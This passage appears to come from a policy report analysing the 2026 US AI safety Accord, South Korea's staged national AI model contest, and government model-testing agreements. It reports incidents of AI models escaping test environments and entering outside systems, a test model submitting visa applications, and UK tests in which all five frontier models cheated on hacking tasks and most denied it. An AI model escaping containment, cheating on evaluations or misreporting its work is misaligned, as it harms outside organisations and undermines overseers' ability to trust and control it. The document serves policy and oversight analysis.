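The controls apply during training as well as deployment, an advance on 2023, when the companies mostly promised to make products safe before releasing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the passage on hacking with recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and models at OpenAI and Meta had also reached beyond their test environments. A promise about released products might not have covered these incidents.

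The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text leaves open whether the four layers should one day become law, and the companies commit to them "regardless of whether this is required". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the reference to future law vague but notes that it keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Trump compared the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

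Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. In its December statement, the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI because the two companies had merged in February 2026, according to Tech Times. xAI was the only one of the six companies that had not signed the 2023 commitments.

Several guests at the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the Accord did not sign it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign, because both had signed in 2023 and scored among the top six. If the Accord prevents stricter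 rules, they can benefit without having to meet its deadlines.

### A draft from one of the signatories

Zuckerberg came up with the Accord and circulated the draft, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner a week earlier. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two people familiar with the lunch told Politico that he and administration officials had helped shape the text beforehand.

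Six weeks before the signing, the White House was considering a stronger measure. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) describes a proposal for a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. Zuckerberg objected to the proposal in a phone call with Trump. He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the whole plan. In May, Zuckerberg, Musk and the investor David Sacks had also phoned Trump to oppose a draft order on government review of new models. Tech Times reports that the review period then shrank from 90 days to 30.

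However, The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a September poll in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Congressional elections were five weeks away.

In Segerson and Miceli's model the regulator makes the offer, but a firm proposed the Accord, at a time when a stricter rule had become more likely. A firm that can move first has reason to propose the least risk reduction that the government will accept in place of the rule. In the earlier example, where the two sides could settle anywhere between 1.5 and 3 units of risk reduction, such a firm would propose 1.5. The order of events does not prove that Zuckerberg wanted the Accord to replace a regulator. He told reporters that it was "a start" and not all that the companies would ever do, and Amodei also called it a start.

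### The Super Intelligence Force and its dates

The Accord contained no dates; those came from a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced its creation on 4 October, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor.

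The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force is due to finish with a report on the risks and opportunities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, counted from the charter's adoption.

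At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the Accord. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

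On 3 December the leaders of the Force met the six signatories and agreed on five steps. An outsider could check some of these steps much more easily than others.

| Deadline | Step | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Ask who leads it, and to whom that person reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Ask the auditor |
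| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Read it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Only possible if the company shares the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Only possible if the company reports the meeting |

The steps become less firm from first to last. A company commits only to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January, so it can miss that date without breaking its commitment.

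The first deadline is only 28 days after the meeting. A company that agrees on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the month has probably been talking to one already. The companies will therefore probably meet the deadline, but this also suggests that the deadline was partly based on a decision they had already made.

The companies also have information that the government needs. According to CNA, the same meeting covered AI companies' findings that affect the security of cryptography, and the government's assessment that these findings pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

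### The six parts compared

With the December dates, the Accord has more of the six parts of an agreement than the 2023 list had.

| Part | 2023 commitments | Accord with the December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 16 companies and the White House | Six companies and the White House |
| Obligation | Eight broad promises | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Target | Vague: Wang and colleagues had to write their own indicators | Five steps, all of them actions |
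| Period | Until regulations on the same subjects came into force | Two deadlines, a month apart |
| Verification | None | An auditor hired by the company, and a committee of its own board |
| Consequence | None stated | None stated |

The most important gap is that the White House has not said what the "minimum internal standards" must contain, though each company must have them by 31 January. The signatories will discuss standards at their regular meetings, so the firms with the most to lose from strict standards will write them.

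The auditor cannot make up for this, because under the Accord the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's standard requires its monitoring system to scan 20 per cent of its agents' sessions and to catch 90 per cent of the break-ins in those sessions. If an auditor's tests confirm both figures, the controls are operating as intended, even though the company is missing 82 per cent of all break-ins. The Canadian chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

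Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Auditors must be "independent", but the passage on auditors does not explain whether, for example, a firm that sells the company other services would qualify.

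That report goes to the company's board committee. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders. This change would cost the companies little and would help the government more than any of the five steps, because officials would see the findings even when the board would prefer to keep them private.

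The public will see even less, because the roadmap is the only one of the five items that the companies have agreed to announce. A company could meet every deadline without publishing its standards, its auditor's findings or its committee's minutes. If Wang and colleagues scored the six companies in a year, they would face the same problem as before.

### What a missed deadline would cost

The Accord attaches no consequence to a missed date, so a company that misses one mainly risks bad publicity. That risk may be enough to make companies take the cheap steps. Suppose hiring an auditor costs $5 million, not hiring one would bring $10 million of bad publicity, and journalists are certain to find out. Leverage is then $10 million, and the company hires the auditor. Now suppose that controls strong enough to prevent break-ins would delay the company's products and cost it $500 million. Outsiders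 have a 10 per cent chance of noticing weak controls, and the bad publicity would again cost $10 million. Leverage is then $1 million, and the company settles for weak controls. Full compliance in January would therefore be weak evidence of how the companies will behave when a step becomes expensive.

The government could still use existing laws. Baker Botts expects the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson leads the commission and helps run the task force, so he could investigate the same companies whose dates he helps set. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the commission might treat this as a deceptive practice. This gives the government some leverage over companies that make false statements, but none over a company that openly admits to being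 late.

Sacks, who now advises Trump, argues that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Both are right about how liability works, but they disagree about which harms to expect. A company that has to pay for a breach of someone's computers has good reason to prevent the next one, but no court could make it pay for a catastrophe.

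### What the Accord could still achieve

The 2023 list set no deadlines. Under the Accord, from 1 January 2027 journalists can ask six named companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer will be newsworthy. People inside a company can also cite the Accord when they ask for staff or a delay, and directors on the board committee have a duty that they may not want to be seen neglecting.

A shared minimum standard can help even companies that already wanted to do more, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. AI developers fear losing ground to a rival that skips safety work. The Accord might ease that fear a little among the six, but it does nothing about competition from Microsoft, Amazon or foreign developers.

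Audits also leave records. If an auditor tells a board committee in March that the company's agents can escape their test environment, and the agents escape in May, investigators can obtain the report and show that the company knew. This is probably the most useful effect of the Accord for a government with few powers of its own. But the companies can anticipate this and may ask their auditors narrow questions.

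The Accord could also make it easier for Congress to pass a law like the one California passed on audit standards in September. By the time Congress considers one, the companies may have teams and auditors in place, so a law would cost them less and they would have less reason to lobby against it. But they would also find it easier to argue that no law is necessary.

### The objections

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the Accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The record of the 2023 commitments does not quite support a verdict that strong, because the leading developers could document around 80 per cent of what they had promised. But they did best where compliance was easy or good for business, and there is no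 evidence that the promises caused much of that compliance.

A more specific objection is that the Accord repeats an old promise. In 2023, five of its six signatories promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence of follow-through at only one of them, Google. In 2026 the same companies promised to empower an internal team to check their controls. The two kinds of team are not identical, and the new promise has a date, but a government gains little by accepting a similar promise a second time.

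The four layers also cover only what a model does and leave out the protection of its weights from theft, the subject on which companies had done worst. Meta and Nvidia, which scored zero on weight security, therefore did not have to promise anything new about it. An agreement that the companies drafted themselves can easily have such gaps, because nobody in the negotiation has a reason to bring up a neglected and expensive problem.

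Kat Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the White House meeting showed that the government was listening to public concern but still believed that regulation inhibits innovation. If the companies agree with her, they will not expect a law when they fall short of their commitments, so they will lose the main reason that economic theory gives for keeping a voluntary promise.

### The roadmaps as the next stage

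None of the five steps falls after 31 January 2027. Any later stages will have to start from the roadmaps that the companies announce in December, so each company is writing the first draft of its own future targets. A company that expects officials to hold it to its roadmap has a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver, and to schedule difficult controls late or leave them out. This is the ratchet effect again, except that the company can keep its targets low by writing a cautious plan, without hiding its performance.

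Six public roadmaps could also give the government a way to compare the companies, which it has lacked. If one developer plans to have an automatic cut-off on every agent by June and another plans the same for the following year, officials can ask the slower company why. They do not need to know what the control costs, because the faster company's roadmap shows that it thinks the earlier date is possible. The comparison would work best if the Force required the roadmaps to cover the same controls in the same format.

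The companies could undermine the comparison by agreeing on similar, modest plans at their regular meetings. Because six competitors would be discussing how fast to introduce costly controls, these meetings deserve the same scrutiny under competition law as the carmakers' pledge received. Ferguson is well placed to scrutinize them, and has already warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

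The Force's report is due twelve days after the last deadline. Its leaders will then know which companies have a team, an auditor and a set of standards, and they can publish this information or keep it private. They can also set new deadlines under which a federal agency would be among those reading the audits. If they neither publish the information nor set new deadlines, the signatories will learn that no one in the government checks whether they meet the Accord's deadlines.

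## South Korea's staged contest for national AI models

The Accord has yet to reach its first deadline, but South Korea has already taken AI developers through two rounds of a contest in which the targets rise every six months and the weakest teams drop out. It is the closest real case of escalating performance targets agreed with AI developers, though the targets cover the models' capabilities rather than their safety. The companies are also far behind the world's leading developers and cannot raise money on the same scale, so the Korean government should have more leverage over them than the White House has over OpenAI or Anthropic.

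### Five teams and a moving goal

On 20 June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited companies to compete to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. According to AI Matters, the ministry would pick up to five teams, evaluate them in stages and narrow them down to two. Their models were to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. Each team would start with 500 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI models, and could get more than 1,000 if it did well.

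The ministry wanted the models to be largely open for others to use. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government's share of the funding would depend on a company's size and on how openly it released its model, so a company could partly choose its own terms, as with the menus of contracts in economic theory.

In August 2025 the ministry chose LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company) and NC AI, from the games industry. Inven Global reported that each team got 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) for data, as well as access to shared data worth 30 billion won. SK Telecom and Naver received no GPUs that year because they had won contracts to rent GPUs to the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

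Teams faced no penalty for missing the 95 per cent goal. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, later said the two finalists would have until the end of 2027 to reach it. Elimination depended on how a team compared with the other Korean teams, so a team could be far below the goal and still advance. NASA, by contrast, paid its spacecraft developers for completing agreed milestones, regardless of how their rivals did.

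### Naver's borrowed encoders

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. It had allotted 40 points to benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 to expert judgement and 25 to user ratings, The Korea Herald reported. LG AI Research came first in all three categories, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud.

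Naver failed the originality requirement. The project required each team to train its own model, but Naver had taken its encoders, which turn video and sound into numbers the rest of the model can use, from an existing open model. In the transcript of the ministry's briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu accepts that developers commonly use outside encoders. The objection was that Naver had left the encoders' weights unchanged instead of training them further.

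Officials cited Naver's own technical report as the evidence. They said they had also checked the other teams' reports and found that those teams had met the requirement. But a company that had described its model less fully might have stayed in the contest, so the decision gives developers a reason to write vaguer reports. A government that relies on companies' disclosures about their safeguards would create the same incentive if it punished companies for being frank.

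Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use frozen encoders. It argued afterwards that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the model, but the ministry replied that the evaluation was over. The ministry also promised more specific standards for the next round, including scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself, which suggests the original call had left the question open. The ministry had the right to interpret the rules, and its interpretation prevailed, as the theory of incomplete contracts predicts.

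### Who needed the GPUs

To fill the vacant place, the ministry opened an extra round to all companies, including those it had just eliminated. Naver and NC AI declined to return. Kakao, a large internet company that had missed the original shortlist, also declined to apply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). An industry insider told the newspaper that many companies saw "limited returns relative to the risks". Digital Today reported that only two consortia applied, led by the start-ups Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs. In February the ministry chose Motif, which had about 30 employees, and gave it 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs.

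The main risk was damage to the reputations of companies that lost. *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (조 and 민, 2026) reports that eliminated companies were branded as failures even when their technology was good, and that share prices plunged. Ryu has acknowledged the stigma and said the ministry had foreseen it.

An invented example shows how this can drive away the strongest companies. Suppose a place in the next round brings computing power worth 40 billion won, one team in four will be eliminated, and elimination costs a company 100 billion won in lost business. A start-up that has no other source of GPUs expects to gain

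40 − ¼ × 100 = 15

billion won, before counting the cost of its own work. A large company that already has most of the GPUs it needs might value the same computing power at only 10 billion won, so it expects to lose 15 billion and stays out. A harsher penalty gives the state more leverage over the companies that take part, but fewer companies take part.

SK Telecom stayed in the contest although, according to Digital Today, it was not due to receive any GPUs until the third stage. It must have wanted something else, perhaps the official title of "K-AI" company and the publicity. Computing power therefore cannot explain all of the state's leverage, even in a programme built around it. Frontier developers in the United States have other ways to get GPUs, so they resemble Naver more than Motif.

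The South Korean government carried out its threats, which the White House has not yet had to do. It dropped one of the country's best-known technology companies in January, and in August it dropped a start-up that had the highest benchmark score. It could bear the loss of both because several other teams were building similar models.

### Motif's elimination

The ministry changed the tests for the second round and based 25 of the 40 benchmark points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which an independent testing company combines a model's results on several difficult tests into a score out of 100. The other 15 points came from tests by a Korean government agency. Ten outside experts judged each team's technology, achievements and plans. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and, for the first time, 185 members of the public.

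Motif's model scored 47 on the index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The Korea Times reported that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. The table shows the points that 세계일보's *과기정통부, ‘독파모’ 2차 세부 점수 공개…종합 SKT 1위* published nine days later. Each team's user score in the table is calculated from its total.

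| Team | Index (25) | Korean tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG AI Research, the lowest-scoring team to advance. It scored 4.1 points higher than LG on the index, but 4.8 lower in the users' ratings and 2.4 lower in the experts' ratings. Without the users' ratings, Motif would have come second and LG last.

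Vice Minister Ryu gave a similar explanation in a briefing reproduced in *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026). Ryu called Motif's technology world-class but said that it had done worse on usability and applicability, which carried 75 points. That figure is too high, since 15 of the 75 points were for the Korean benchmark tests. In the ministry's later account, usability carried 40 points, made up of 15 of the experts' points and all 25 of the users'.

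Motif at first accepted the result but then filed an objection, which it made public on 27 August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company asked for the detailed scores and the reasons behind them. Motif also complained that the scoring formula had reduced a 16-point gap on the index to about 4 points. It did not ask the ministry to reinstate it and said it would not take part in the third round.

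The complaint about the formula has some merit. The ministry multiplied each index score by 25/100, but the best model in the world scored only 63 at the time, so no team could realistically earn more than about 16 of the 25 points. The ministry could reasonably have given full marks for matching the world's best model, or for being the best of the four. The table shows how the two lowest-scoring teams would have fared, with all other points unchanged.

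| Full 25 points for | Motif's total | LG's total | Team eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect score of 100 (the ministry's rule) | 65.8 | 69.0 | Motif |
| Matching the world's best model | 72.8 | 73.6 | Motif |
| Being the best of the four teams | 78.9 | 77.6 | LG AI Research |

The ministry could have eliminated a different company with the same tests and weights by converting scores into points differently. This does not show that its choice was wrong. A country that wants its industries to use a model has good reason to ask users about it. The full-marks rule, which would have saved Motif, also depends more than the other rules on which companies take part.

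### The ministry's defence

The ministry replied that it had not imposed the rules. It said it had consulted the four teams several times, and that none had objected to the final plan before the evaluation (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation*). It described the targets and criteria as a "moving target" that it revised every six months to keep up with the technology. On the night of 27 August, it published the detailed scores with the other teams' agreement.

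A company's prior agreement is a good defence against complaints it makes only after losing. That defence is weaker when companies need the state's GPUs and will face the same officials again. Some companies may also not have worked out how the formula would affect their scores.

Motif also wanted to know whether users could tell whose model they were rating, and they could. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry had rejected blind tests because users can often identify a model by asking it questions. In a test that isn't blind, a start-up with 30 employees could easily lose a few points to better-known companies, but no published evidence shows that Motif did.

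Rival teams took the ministry's side, complaining that Motif was attacking the evaluation without answering the doubts about its own model (장, 김 and 이, 2026, *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*). Motif had faced suspicions that it had trained its model specifically to do well on the tests. The ministry said these suspicions had not affected the result, because Artificial Analysis had investigated and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

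On 10 September the agency that runs the project answered Motif's six-page objection with one word, "dismissed". Kim (2026), in *Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement*, quotes a Motif representative asking, "Is this all there is?" The ministry said officials would explain the decision to the company in person. The objection had made the detailed scores public, but it did not reveal how the experts had reached their judgements. Motif had asked, for example, how they had used their questions about whether it had major foreign shareholders.

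### What an outside benchmark can reveal

In the first round, the ministry combined common benchmarks with others that the teams proposed, and each team chose the foreign model it would be compared with. LG AI Research outperformed its chosen model and came first. In the second round, all the teams took the same outside tests, and LG came last on the index. The two rounds tested different models, so LG may not have picked an easy comparison the first time. But officials who had seen only the first results would have had little idea how far LG was from the frontier.

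A common outside test therefore reduced the information asymmetry between the ministry and the teams at low cost. It worked because the teams had to hand over the models they wanted to be judged on, and because a better score helped them win. Neither condition holds for the most worrying safety questions, because a developer can keep its most powerful model inside the company and has no reason to help testers find a dangerous ability.

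Even for capability, the index gave the ministry only part of the information it wanted. The National Assembly's research service has suggested judging the project by how many people and companies use the models, their market share and their contribution to Korean industry. But Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University has said that there is too little objective data on the use of Korean models, so evaluators have to rely on subjective judgement. Officials who want to know whether a safeguard works outside the laboratory have a similar problem.

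### The distance to the frontier

In August 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus had the highest score in the world on the index, 63, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). The government said that a model needed more than 57 points to reach the goal of 95 per cent, which implies a top score of 60. With a top score of 63, a model would need about 60 points.

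| Team | Index score | Share of the best score | Points below the 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 75% | 13 |
| Upstage | 37 | 59% | 23 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 56% | 25 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 49% | 29 |

The ministry presented the results as progress. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world narrowed from 19 points in the first round to 16 in the second. However, the 16-point gap was for Motif's model, which is no longer in the contest. The best remaining model, Upstage's, was 26 points behind the world's best.

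These shares are only a rough guide, because a point on the index may be harder to gain at 60 than at 35. The target rises with the best score, so a team could improve quickly and still miss it. If the best score rises by 10 points, to 73, by the end of 2027, the target rises to about 69, and Upstage has to gain 32 points to reach it.

A target set relative to the best models keeps up with the technology without renegotiation, unlike Britain's energy targets. It should also avoid most of the ratchet effect, since none of the Korean teams leads the world. LG AI Research had even set itself a goal of more than 100 per cent of the best models' performance. But companies that sell AI want to look capable anyway, so the contest is a weak test of whether a moving target stops them from holding back.

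The state's support did not keep up with its target, which depended on what the richest AI companies in the world could build. Within its budget, the state provided each supported team with about 500 GPUs in the second half of 2025, 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half, when renting them cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has since said that the project's level of support makes a frontier-class model hard to achieve. The teams had little reason to point out this shortfall while they were competing for the state's GPUs.

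### A second programme before the first has finished

On the day Motif published its objection, Bae questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still suited a technology that changes every three to six months. By late September, Korean media were reporting that the ministry might cancel the final round. Bae replied on Facebook that the third evaluation would go ahead and that Korea should pursue frontier AI at the same time, according to the Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

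Under the new plan, which Ryu announced on 2 October, the contest will continue with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and its two finalists are due in February 2027 instead of at the end of 2026. The government has also proposed a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), almost nine times the contest's budget of 530 billion won. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data.

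Under the frontier programme the state would buy shares instead of giving grants, and companies would have to match its investment with private money. The ministry may set up a joint company in which several developers pool their staff and GPUs. Ryu wants the state to buy shares so that the public would share in any profits. Depending on the terms, the state may also get a vote and access to the company's accounts, from which it could learn things that no benchmark measures. But with a single joint company, the state would have no rivals to compare it with and no other team to turn to if it failed.

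Ryu defended the change by saying that nobody could have foreseen how fast AI would advance after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos in April 2026. Two days earlier, Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the National Assembly, had criticised the government's review of the project in a Facebook post. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and that Korea lacked a strategy. Han's criticism is fair about the goal, since the ministry had tied it to the frontier because it expected the frontier to move. It is harder to blame the ministry for underestimating the cost of keeping up.

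The ministry broke no legal commitment. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* quotes Ryu pointing out that the application guidelines allowed the government to adjust or suspend support depending on its budget. Such a clause protects taxpayers but weakens the state's leverage, because a team will work less hard for a prize the state can shrink. Ryu says each finalist will still get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. However, the ministry has not set aside a separate GPU budget for the contest, so these GPUs will apparently have to come from the frontier programme, which has no plan yet for allocating them.

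This is the commitment problem from the theory of repeated agreements. Companies preparing for the last round told 조 and 민 that they no longer knew how a year of competition would end or how it would connect with later policy. But all three teams were still in the contest in October, so there is no sign yet that the uncertainty has made them invest less. The new money may even have encouraged them, because the ministry is considering giving the finalists priority in the frontier programme.

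Academics disagree about whether the contest is still worth finishing. In The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies will prefer a frontier model once one exists, so it may be better to concentrate funding on that. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University sees a use for smaller and specialised models too, and wants the government to say what the frontier programme should achieve, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The two winners in February can join the frontier programme or keep developing their own models for industry. They will have about a month to decide, as the programme is due to start in March.

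## Testing agreements and what the state learns from them

South Korea's ministry learned how far its teams were from the frontier because the teams had to hand over their models. The United States and Britain also test models from leading developers, but only because the developers agree to supply them. These voluntary agreements are the two governments' main source of independent information about what the models can do.

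### The American agreements

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the autumn of 2026 it took a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the Accord in September, were not among these five companies.

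NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 attack tasks without its safeguards and 6 with them. Testers who saw only the public version would record 6 and could not tell whether the model was weak or its safeguards were good. The difference matters if somebody steals the model's weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. Testing both versions also shows how well the safeguards work. In this example, they block nine-tenths of the attack tasks the model could otherwise complete.

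According to the announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". If the testers find a problem, the developer decides what to do about it, so the state can learn about a problem without having the leverage to get it fixed. The testers also have a reason to avoid disputes with developers, because a developer that stopped supplying models would leave them with little to test before release.

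### The June order and the unpublished framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route for testing, which covers only a model's ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

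But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer that allowed only two would comply. The period is counted back from the planned release date, so it never begins for a model the developer intends to keep for itself. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but does not have to. The order rules out mandatory licensing and gives officials no new power to delay a release if the results alarm them.

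The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. This prospect might make developers take the reviews more seriously, but it could also make them more guarded, since what they reveal now may shape the rules they face later.

The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August and arranged to brief companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or say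 which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive".

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. Officials also keep secret who took part, which those reasons do not explain. A voluntary scheme depends heavily on reputation, and a company that refuses a review risks no embarrassment if nobody outside the government finds out.

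### Britain's five-month test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, also gets access to some models before launch. This cooperation is voluntary, as is OpenAI's memorandum with the technology ministry. AISI still publishes results about named models, whereas the White House told CAISI in June to stop doing so.

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest test of hacking ability. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building it, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute said the test "was solved the first time we used it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

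Once a model has solved the hardest test, testers know that it has passed that level but not by how much. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had also done original security research, which AISI had not seen before. The simulated network had no human defenders, though, so the result does not mean that a well-guarded company would be compromised in five hours. For a staged agreement, the five-month figure is more worrying, because a state that gets a model for 30 days must already have built its tests and has no time to build harder ones if they turn out to be too easy.

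Tests can also reveal how a model behaves. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). To know how a model solved a task, testers therefore need a record of what it did, because they cannot rely on its own account.

Many tests of AI agents have not looked at such records. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether it had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake made along the way. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

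### What a submitted model cannot show

The table sets out what a state needs to know to set a good safety target and how much of it testing can supply.

| What the state needs to know | What it learns by testing a submitted model | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the model could be | At least what it did in the tests | Harder tests, and longer access |
| How well its safeguards work | A good deal, if testers get it with and without them | Records of attacks on the public version |
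| What better safeguards would cost | Almost nothing | Audited spending, and comparison with rivals |
| What the developer's models did during training | Almost nothing | Logs and incident reports |
| What models the developer keeps for its own use | Nothing, unless it submits them | A full list of models, with a right to test them |

The earlier worked example assumed that the state knew each unit of risk reduction was worth $12 million. Tests of dangerous abilities help the state estimate that value, because better safeguards are worth more if a model can break into a company's network. But the results do not show what those safeguards would cost, so the developer can still exaggerate the cost.

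Models kept for internal use may be the largest gap in what states learn from testing agreements. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of the same report, reports that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests.

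Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but it would remove the most capable models from a review system that starts from a planned release. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but under a voluntary agreement the developer can decide which ones to send.

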